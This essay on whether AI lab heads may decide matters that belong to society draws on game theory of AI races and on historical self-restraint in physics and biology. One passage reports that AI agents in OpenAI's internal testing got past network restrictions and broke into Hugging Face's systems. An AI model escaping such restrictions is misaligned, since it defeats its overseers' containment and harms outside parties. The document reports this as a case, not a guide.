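# Can individual researchers or lab heads be responsible for decisions that belong to society?

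## What makes a research decision one that no single person can settle?

Some research decisions affect everyone but fall to one scientist or company head because no wider body exists to make them. Artificial intelligence is the current example. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models, and at each one a single person, usually the chief executive, has the final word on research and releases. In November 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival lab OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

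The heads of frontier AI labs are unelected, as are the heads of car makers and film studios. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, argued that technology is not a matter for a vote. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues the opposite, that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all. The two sides disagree about whether a frontier lab's choices are collective-level decisions, meaning decisions that a legislature, regulator, profession, group of states or other body acting for the people affected ought to make. Three features distinguish these decisions from ordinary business.

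One reason a single person cannot settle a research decision is that it imposes risk on people who have no say in it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. That is one researcher's judgement, and nobody can check it against a track record. But even a 0.1% chance would mean about eight million expected deaths, nearly all of them among people outside the labs. Risk to bystanders is not enough by itself. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk, but a legislature wrote the speed limits, and the pedestrians could vote for or against its members. At the time of the *60 Minutes* interview with Anthropic's CEO, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI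 developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

The result also depends on what rivals do. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who inside and outside the labs has the power to stop them, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." A company that pauses while the rest go on could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. This holds even if every lab head would prefer a slower pace, and several said in September 2026 that they would.

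The last mark is that a lab head weighs goods he has no authority to weigh, which is harder to see because it looks like expertise. Amodei thinks AI could help find cures for most cancers, and that it could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that when he was asked in September 2026 about a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he gave the loss of "the medical cures" as one of his reasons for opposing it. He may well be right. But while his knowledge of machine learning helps him estimate how likely the cures and the job losses are, it gives him no special standing to decide how many lost jobs a cure is worth, or how much danger to one person justifies a benefit to another. No public procedure chose him to decide this either. In an interview reported in Angelo's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei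 expresses deep discomfort*, he said that power in the industry gathered in a few hands "almost overnight, almost by accident".

A lab head can take a decision that bears all three marks, but he cannot settle it alone. He can decide whether his own company trains a certain kind of model, but not whether anyone else does, and he cannot make his weighing of the benefits and dangers binding on people who would weigh them differently. Settling the decision requires a collective mechanism, which is a standing arrangement (such as a law, a regulator or an enforced agreement) that can take the decision and make it hold.

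### Four senses of "responsible"

Whether Amodei is responsible for where AI is going depends on what the questioner means by "responsible." Four senses of the word come up often in this debate, and people switch between them without noticing.

In its weakest sense, being responsible for an outcome means only causing it. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff describes a visitor who is walking down a hall when a running child knocks hard into him and he stumbles into a Ming vase. His stumble helped cause the damage, but no sensible owner would blame him.

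A duty towards an outcome is different because it exists before anything has happened. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a study of how people assign causes and blame, discusses a siege in which a barrister was shot. Before anyone fired, the police command had the job of safeguarding bystanders, relatives and its own officers. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility. It can be a responsibility to perform an action or to secure a result, a distinction that *The Food Warden*, a study of safety in synthetic biology, takes from the philosopher Robert Goodin. A lab that runs every safety test it promised has performed the required action, but if the released model then helps someone make a weapon, the lab has still failed to secure the result.

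People become answerable for an act after it happens. In Duff's example, a driver who damages a parked car owes its owner an explanation. He does wrong if he walks off without giving one, even if he swerved to avoid a small boy. Blame requires more. A driver who swerved to avoid a snail owes the same explanation, but he is also at fault, even if he explains truthfully. Answerability and blame together make up backward-looking responsibility. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, lists the usual conditions for this responsibility: freedom of action, foreseeability, wrongdoing, causality and capacity.

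Lab heads who keep going usually argue that less careful people would otherwise take the lead. On Duff's account this is a justification, like that of a driver who swerves to save a boy, admits that he did the damage and claims that he was right to. A driver who has a fit at the wheel, by contrast, is not acting at all. Competition does not coerce a lab head the way a gunman would. So even if the defence succeeds completely, the lab head is still answerable for the decision, and the remaining question is whether the danger he meant to avert was serious enough to justify the damage.

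In Duff's *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, being responsible means that some person or body holds you responsible within a social practice. When Cooper asked his question, it was unclear who filled that role. A journalist may ask and viewers may listen, but neither can do much with the answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve the word "accountability" for cases in which an explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction.

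Rivalry complicates matters further, because philosophers commonly hold that nobody can be responsible for what lies beyond their control, and no lab head controls the other labs. van de Poel and Sand, who write on the ethics of technological risk, ask what kind of control each kind of responsibility requires. The answer need not be the same for all of them. It would be odd to blame one chief executive for the whole race, and not at all odd to say that he has a duty to help bring it under control. Nor does the guilt of others reduce his own. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a paper on public health, makes the point with two independent assassins who each shoot the mayor, either bullet being enough to kill her. Each is fully responsible. (Inside a laboratory, where hundreds of people each contribute a little, the sharing is less tidy; philosophers call this the problem of many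 hands.)

### The double bind as a game between two labs

Even a lab head who accepts all of these duties may find no good way to fulfill them. If he continues, he adds to a danger he believes is real, and if he stops, he loses his influence and the danger remains. In this double bind, both choices look wrong to him because the good option requires others to act too.

A small game illustrates the problem and shows that it has two versions with different remedies. Two labs each choose whether to pause or continue a dangerous line of work. Each lab's number measures how good it considers the outcome, and Lab A's number comes first. *T* is the reward for continuing while the other lab pauses.

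| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| **Lab A continues** | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause or continue. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by 1 if it continues, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a lab that is certain its rival will pause still gains by continuing. An enforced penalty of more than 1 on any lab that continues would solve it, because each lab would then do better by pausing, whatever the other did.

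Now suppose that continuing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a lab racing by itself can still lose control of what it builds and may not survive to benefit from its lead. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing then gives A 3*p* on average, and continuing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Pausing does at least as well when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, that is, when A thinks B is at least 50% likely to pause. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Each lab wants to do what the other does, so inspections that let each see that the other has stopped may be enough to get both to pause. The confidence they need depends on *T*, the value of continuing alone. For any *T* between 1 and 3, the threshold is 1/(4 − *T*), so at 2.5 a lab must think its rival at least two-thirds likely to pause, and as *T* approaches 3 it must be nearly certain.

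The literature is split on which version the labs are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses alone loses and everyone cuts safety to the minimum. But this formula has no term for a catastrophe that strikes both sides, and that omission is bound to make *T* look large.

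In two other papers, the models include the shared catastrophe, and racing is no longer inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed of development at each moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, steady racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is moderate, both are stable, as in the stag hunt. When it is high, racing is no longer stable. (In the table, if the payoff for both continuing changes from 1 to −1 and *T* stays at 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does.) Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern for two states, assuming that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe.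 They add a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, they concede that the room for a stable moratorium (an agreed halt) currently looks limited, and they find racing hardest to avoid when the rivals are closely matched.

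Fudenberg and Koh also limit the claim that only enforcement helps in a prisoner's dilemma to games played once. If the labs play repeatedly, the threat of a future race can enforce a pause. With the payoffs above, a lab that breaks a pause gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so it has no net gain from breaking the pause as long as the next round matters at least a third as much as this one. But the threat works only if the rival notices the breach. The longer a lab can hide its new capabilities, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and the weaker the threat becomes.

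Real labs differ from the two in the table in several ways, most of which make pausing harder. One difference is that there are more than two labs. If a lab has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the pause, and their choices are independent, each rival must be about 84% likely to pause for there to be a 50% chance that all four do. Another is that governments are involved. A government could impose the penalty that its own labs need, but it is playing the same game against other governments. Amodei calls the question of whether the United States should slow down if China will not "the toughest dilemma", and he thinks the military rewards for pulling ahead are very large. In the table's terms, that would put *T* between states closer to 4 than to 2.

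The table includes only the labs' own payoffs, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but the table omits the harm a race would do to those people. It also omits the harm a pause would do to patients waiting for a drug. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took losses to society into account, but they also mention critics who fear that a government-imposed slowdown would mainly protect the firms already in front. The payoff of 3 that each lab gets from a pause could therefore come from a safety measure or a cartel.

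People also disagree about the risk itself. Rogelberg reports that when Anthropic announced it had stopped a large AI-run cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those sounding the alarm of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Suppose one lab head believes continuing alone is worth 2 and knows that his rival believes it is worth 4. He should expect the rival to continue, so he should continue too, and the pause fails even if neither of them is reckless.

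### Four AI decisions as test cases

The phrase "deciding about AI" is too vague to assign anyone responsibility for it. Four decisions come up repeatedly at frontier labs, and they have the three marks to different degrees.

The earliest is the decision to start a large training run, the months of computation that produce a new model. A lab makes much of this decision before the run begins, when it signs contracts for the computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Training runs are the clearest case of the hidden-capability problem, because rivals can see little of what goes on inside them. A model can also be dangerous before its lab releases it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got past network restrictions and broke into parts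 of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These events had already contradicted an assumption Fudenberg and Koh make when they add secrecy to their game, that hidden capabilities create risk only once a firm deploys them.

The next decision is to use a new model to build its successor. When this happens with no human involvement, it is recursive self-improvement. This decision most challenges the idea that rival labs can restrain each other over time, because a lab that gets far enough ahead in one round may not have to worry about the next. It also leaves people inside and outside the lab less time to check the work.

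The public sees the decision to release a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as the last of potentially hundreds, made close to inevitable by earlier choices about which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A lab that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it after release, but cannot undo what users have already done with it.

A single lab can decide to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or the methods behind it, and no later vote or law can take them back. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the weights, run them and remove the model's safeguards, and a rival can build on the methods.

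## How did physicists and biologists handle decisions of this kind?

In early 1939 a few physicists had to decide whether to publish a result that nobody could take back. The previous December, researchers in Germany and Scandinavia had discovered fission, in which a neutron (a particle found in atomic nuclei) splits a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might run a power station or destroy a city. No government had a policy on such results, and no academy or journal had the authority to hold them back, so each laboratory decided for itself.

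### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy repugnant and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

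On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris, guessing correctly that Joliot's group was also studying whether fission releases neutrons. He warned of extremely dangerous bombs, suggested that perhaps physicists should hold back publication, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

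Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to delay publication, and he agreed because he was outvoted. Once the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, the French would have to do the same, because the physicists at Columbia could read French results without revealing their own.

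Over the next few weeks Szilard and his friends nearly set up, by telegram, a collective system for delaying publication. Under their plan, physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt secured the credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but agreed to go along. Szilard's group also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

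Joliot refused to withhold publication, and in early April he cabled, "My opinion is to publish now." Weart lists several reasons that Joliot's colleagues later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. He doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The French thought nuclear power was much nearer than a bomb, and they might struggle to raise money for it if others published first. They also expected the manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a mistaken press report had led them to believe that American scientists had already announced the key finding.

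He published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and wrote to their governments, which began to support research on uranium. Weart judges that Szilard's plan failed "after coming within an inch of success". That may be generous, since German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. The plan needed every group to agree, so the least worried group decided for all of them, a pattern philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

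Joliot's choice looks worse now than it did then. No one had yet thought seriously about separating large amounts of the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and no one had discovered plutonium. He was right that a bomb made from tons of ordinary uranium was unlikely. But his group wrongly believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to count neutrons, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. They turned down a pact because they thought it would need many members, when a few would have been enough.

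After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States mostly continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to deal with secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists extra for the publications they would have to give up. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral told him that scientists could impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, but that the government itself would do nothing.

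The physicists censored themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and he lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret. Columbia's George Pegram, who was in administrative charge of the group, eventually told him to do so. That figure probably mattered more than anything else the physicists withheld. Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, a mistake that Fermi's figure would have revealed. They abandoned carbon and depended instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

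In June two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published the first step towards making plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he wrote to journal editors to ask for papers on fission before they printed them. He promised authors eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation and more than a year before the United States entered the war. Breit asked for much the same restraint as Szilard had, but he had an official letterhead and made his request as France was falling.

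These physicists withheld results, but none of them stopped the research. Szilard wanted a bomb before Germany had one, and in 1939 he had drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the US government to act. The army later took over the work and the secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, known as the Manhattan Project, let each worker know only what the job required. The physicists had wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from Hitler, but under Groves secrecy also kept them from discussing the bomb with one another or with the public.

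### The scientists and the bomb, 1944 and 1945

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the head of intelligence produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the contents were largely invented. The intelligence chief agreed but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

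Rotblat's departure changed nothing at Los Alamos, and it is hard to see how it could have, since a resignation can influence colleagues only if they know the reason for it. Both before he left and long afterwards, he talked to colleagues about why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that these scientists all had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He moved into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. Forty years after leaving, he said he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

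Nobody had the authority to take the decision in 1939, but by 1945 the choice to use the bomb belonged to President Truman, and a group of officials and scientists called the Interim Committee was to recommend how to use it, as *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, explains. But the committee met in secret, and the public could not object because it did not know about the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory set up a group under the physicist James Franck to study the question only after the committee had reached this conclusion.

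Franck, Hughes and colleagues completed *The Franck Report* on 11 June 1945. They did not claim authority on national policy, but asked to be heard because they belonged to a "small group of citizens" who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but that the scale of this danger no longer allowed it.

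Most of the Franck Report is a strategic argument. The report argued that other countries would have the bomb within about ten years whatever the United States did, because the basic science was common knowledge. Only an international agreement with real inspection could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust such an agreement required. The group therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If international control was hopeless, the report argued, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked, so the United States should keep quiet for as long as possible and extend its lead. Franck and his colleagues wanted a larger body to make the decision rather than make it themselves, and they noted that if the government sounded out public opinion at home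 and abroad before using the weapon, other nations might "assume a share of the responsibility".

Five days later the Interim Committee's own scientific panel reported. Its members were Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They ended, in the next paragraph, with the disclaimer that as scientists they had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised.

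The panel's two statements are hard to reconcile. It gave a definite recommendation on the gravest political question of the war, then disclaimed the expertise that gave the recommendation its weight. If its members had no special competence, they could have answered as ordinary citizens or declined to answer. On the technical matters they did understand, they wrote only that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. That was partly a judgement about Japanese politics. They could have assessed the technical part, but Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, finds that the project put no technical effort into working out how a bloodless demonstration might succeed.

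Meanwhile Szilard was drafting a petition to the president. In a letter to colleagues at other sites (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that people widely blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that American scientists who kept silent would have less excuse. He had at first opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened the text through several drafts. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it.

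Teller had declined to sign, and he gave his reasons in early July, before Szilard had settled on the milder wording. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". He would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were sound, but he did not think he should start protesting. His main point, as he called it, was that the accident of having built "this dreadful thing" should not give him and his colleagues a voice in how to use it. That responsibility had to pass to "the people as a whole", who could take it up only if they knew the facts. So the only cause he felt entitled to pursue was an end to the secrecy.

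This is a strong principle, since skill in physics is a poor reason for giving someone more say than a soldier or a taxpayer over whether to bomb a city. But the public could not take responsibility for the decision in July 1945 and would learn of it only afterwards, because the bomb was secret and Teller expected it to remain so until the military situation allowed otherwise. In practice he left the decision with the Interim Committee and the army, which had already made up their minds. He also did not keep entirely out of the question, since he wrote in the same letter that combat use "might even be the best thing" for showing people that the next war would be fatal.

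Teller later told a different story. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes him as saying that Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having listened. If so, Oppenheimer gave this advice within weeks of signing the panel's recommendation for military use. The story deserves some caution, because Teller told it decades later, when he liked to suggest that he had opposed the bombing. It does fit Wellerstein's report that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of his letter at the time, with a note saying he believed they agreed, at least on the main points.

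Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August. By the time it reached the War Department, the secretary of war was in Europe, and his assistant filed it as secret. Many of the signers were junior staff, and the Nuclear Museum reports that few of them went on working in the weapons industry, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Someone drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text with job titles taken from those lists, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

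The petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind. Still, the decision in 1945 was properly his to make, and the scientists wrote to him through the chain of command, as conscientious employees are supposed to do. The people who controlled that chain did not want him to read the petition.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists went further than the physicists had and stopped experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the next experiments.

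Other researchers soon wrote to laboratories asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the same tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up two years before. "I was really shocked," Berg said. By 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids were asking the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee.

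In July 1974 *Science* published the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked for caution, but not a halt, in experiments linking ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile science. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. Finally, it called for an international meeting early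 the next year.

The letter asked scientists to wait only until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, and it named the people who should do the evaluating. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid technique and whose laboratories were among the best able to go ahead. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

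In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to lift the halt under strict rules, which a committee chaired by the NIH director turned into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment with a level of containment. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and an exit shower. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. The second of its three levels required a strain so weak that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

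Congress, states and cities considered laws to control the research in the 1970s, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine. The guidelines worked anyway, partly because biologists were used to NIH committees and partly because the NIH paid for most of the research and could stop paying. As researchers gained experience and the feared organisms did not appear, the NIH relaxed the rules.

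Biologists remember the Asilomar conference as a triumph. Critics accept that it made laboratories safer but object to who took part and what they left out. The organisers had excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that they reduced a question about the future of genetic engineering to one about accidental escapes from the laboratory, which biologists were best placed to answer. They also set aside the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess it. Farmers, ecologists and consumers later raised those questions in the long fight over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Some of the most vocal scientific opponents of the research stayed away and sent an open letter accusing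 molecular biologists of usurping a public decision.

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the model of self-regulation it established, which scientists still hold up for others to copy. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the world's concerns about new technologies seriously.

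Critics of the narrow agenda at Asilomar are largely right, but they rarely consider the risk of a broader one. Four days was enough time to agree on airlocks and weakened bacteria, but not on patents, farming and the ethics of changing living things, and the moratorium might well have collapsed while people argued. A narrow agenda was a sensible way to handle an urgent hazard. The mistake was to treat the remaining questions as settled after the meeting.

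### Bird flu, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

In 2011, as in 1939, the results themselves were dangerous. With NIH funding, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. They wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, but a list of those mutations could also help someone make a pandemic strain. This is the usual problem with dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and serious harm. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised the US government on such cases, first examined the papers after both men had finished the experiments and submitted their results to journals.

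In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. It had no power to compel anyone, and no system existed for giving the full details only to people who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The researchers did not end the pause until January 2013, after several governments had set out conditions for the work.

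The US government then used its funding to control this kind of research. In 2012 it began requiring reviews of federally funded work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals. It resumed funding them in 2017, with a special review. A broader policy written in 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025, but the week it was due, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. He also asked for a plan to cover research that the government does not fund, which the funding rules did not cover.

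A policy built around a list of named pathogens would not have prompted researchers at one American drug company to consider how their AI models could be misused. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how they designed the models to avoid toxic molecules, then reversed that goal for a security conference. In under six hours, the models produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including a known nerve agent. The researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but this misuse had never occurred to them.

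No comparable funder controlled the editing of human embryos. CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of altering DNA, had made it possible to change genes that children would pass on to their own children. In March 2015, according to Issues in Science and Technology, Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined a call for a worldwide moratorium on such changes. An international summit that December called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed to it, but no one had the job of enforcing that statement.

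In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese ministry rules had barred this since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. The norm was clear and nearly everyone in the field followed it, but one researcher was able to break it with a clinic's cooperation. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him. None warned the public, and it was not obvious whom they should have told. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

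Biologists issued the most recent of these warnings much earlier in the technology's development. Natural proteins and DNA are built from molecules with a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and might spread without natural predators. They recommended that nobody try to create one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who co-wrote the paper, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave that work up.

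"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Its proposed restrictions did not cover individual mirror molecules, which are useful in drugs. Scientists have since discussed the question at a series of international meetings, beginning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but the recommendation is not binding on laboratories. Some biologists think the danger is overstated and worry that a broad ban would also block harmless work. Nobody has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium that was nearly finished, so scientists' willingness to hold back has not been seriously tested.

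### Why restraint held or failed

The number of groups able to do the work mattered, and so did each group's beliefs about the others. Joliot refused to join a pact among a few laboratories because he imagined many competitors. In 1974, researchers who wondered whether the leaders would cheat could see that those leaders had signed the letter. The flu pause worked similarly because the specialists who signed it made up much of a small field. Embryo editing required only common laboratory tools and a fertility clinic, and no list of signatories could have covered everyone who had access to both.

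Financial incentives were weaker in most of these cases than they are in AI. The French hoped for funds to develop nuclear power, which gave them a reason to oppose secrecy. In 1974 recombinant DNA had no products and almost no investors. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. If the letter had come five years later, some of its signatories would also have been asking shareholders to wait. The biologists paused for months and lost some time and priority, whereas a frontier lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computers must pay for them whether or not it trains a model.

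Breaches were easiest to catch when researchers needed someone else to publish or fund their work. Breit could control fission papers because physicists published in a few journals and the editors cooperated. Researchers seeking NIH grants had to describe their experiments to get the money. He Jiankui's work became public only after the twins were conceived, when nobody could prevent the harm. Journals are a poor checkpoint when the experiment itself is dangerous because, as with the flu papers, the virus already exists by the time an editor sees the manuscript.

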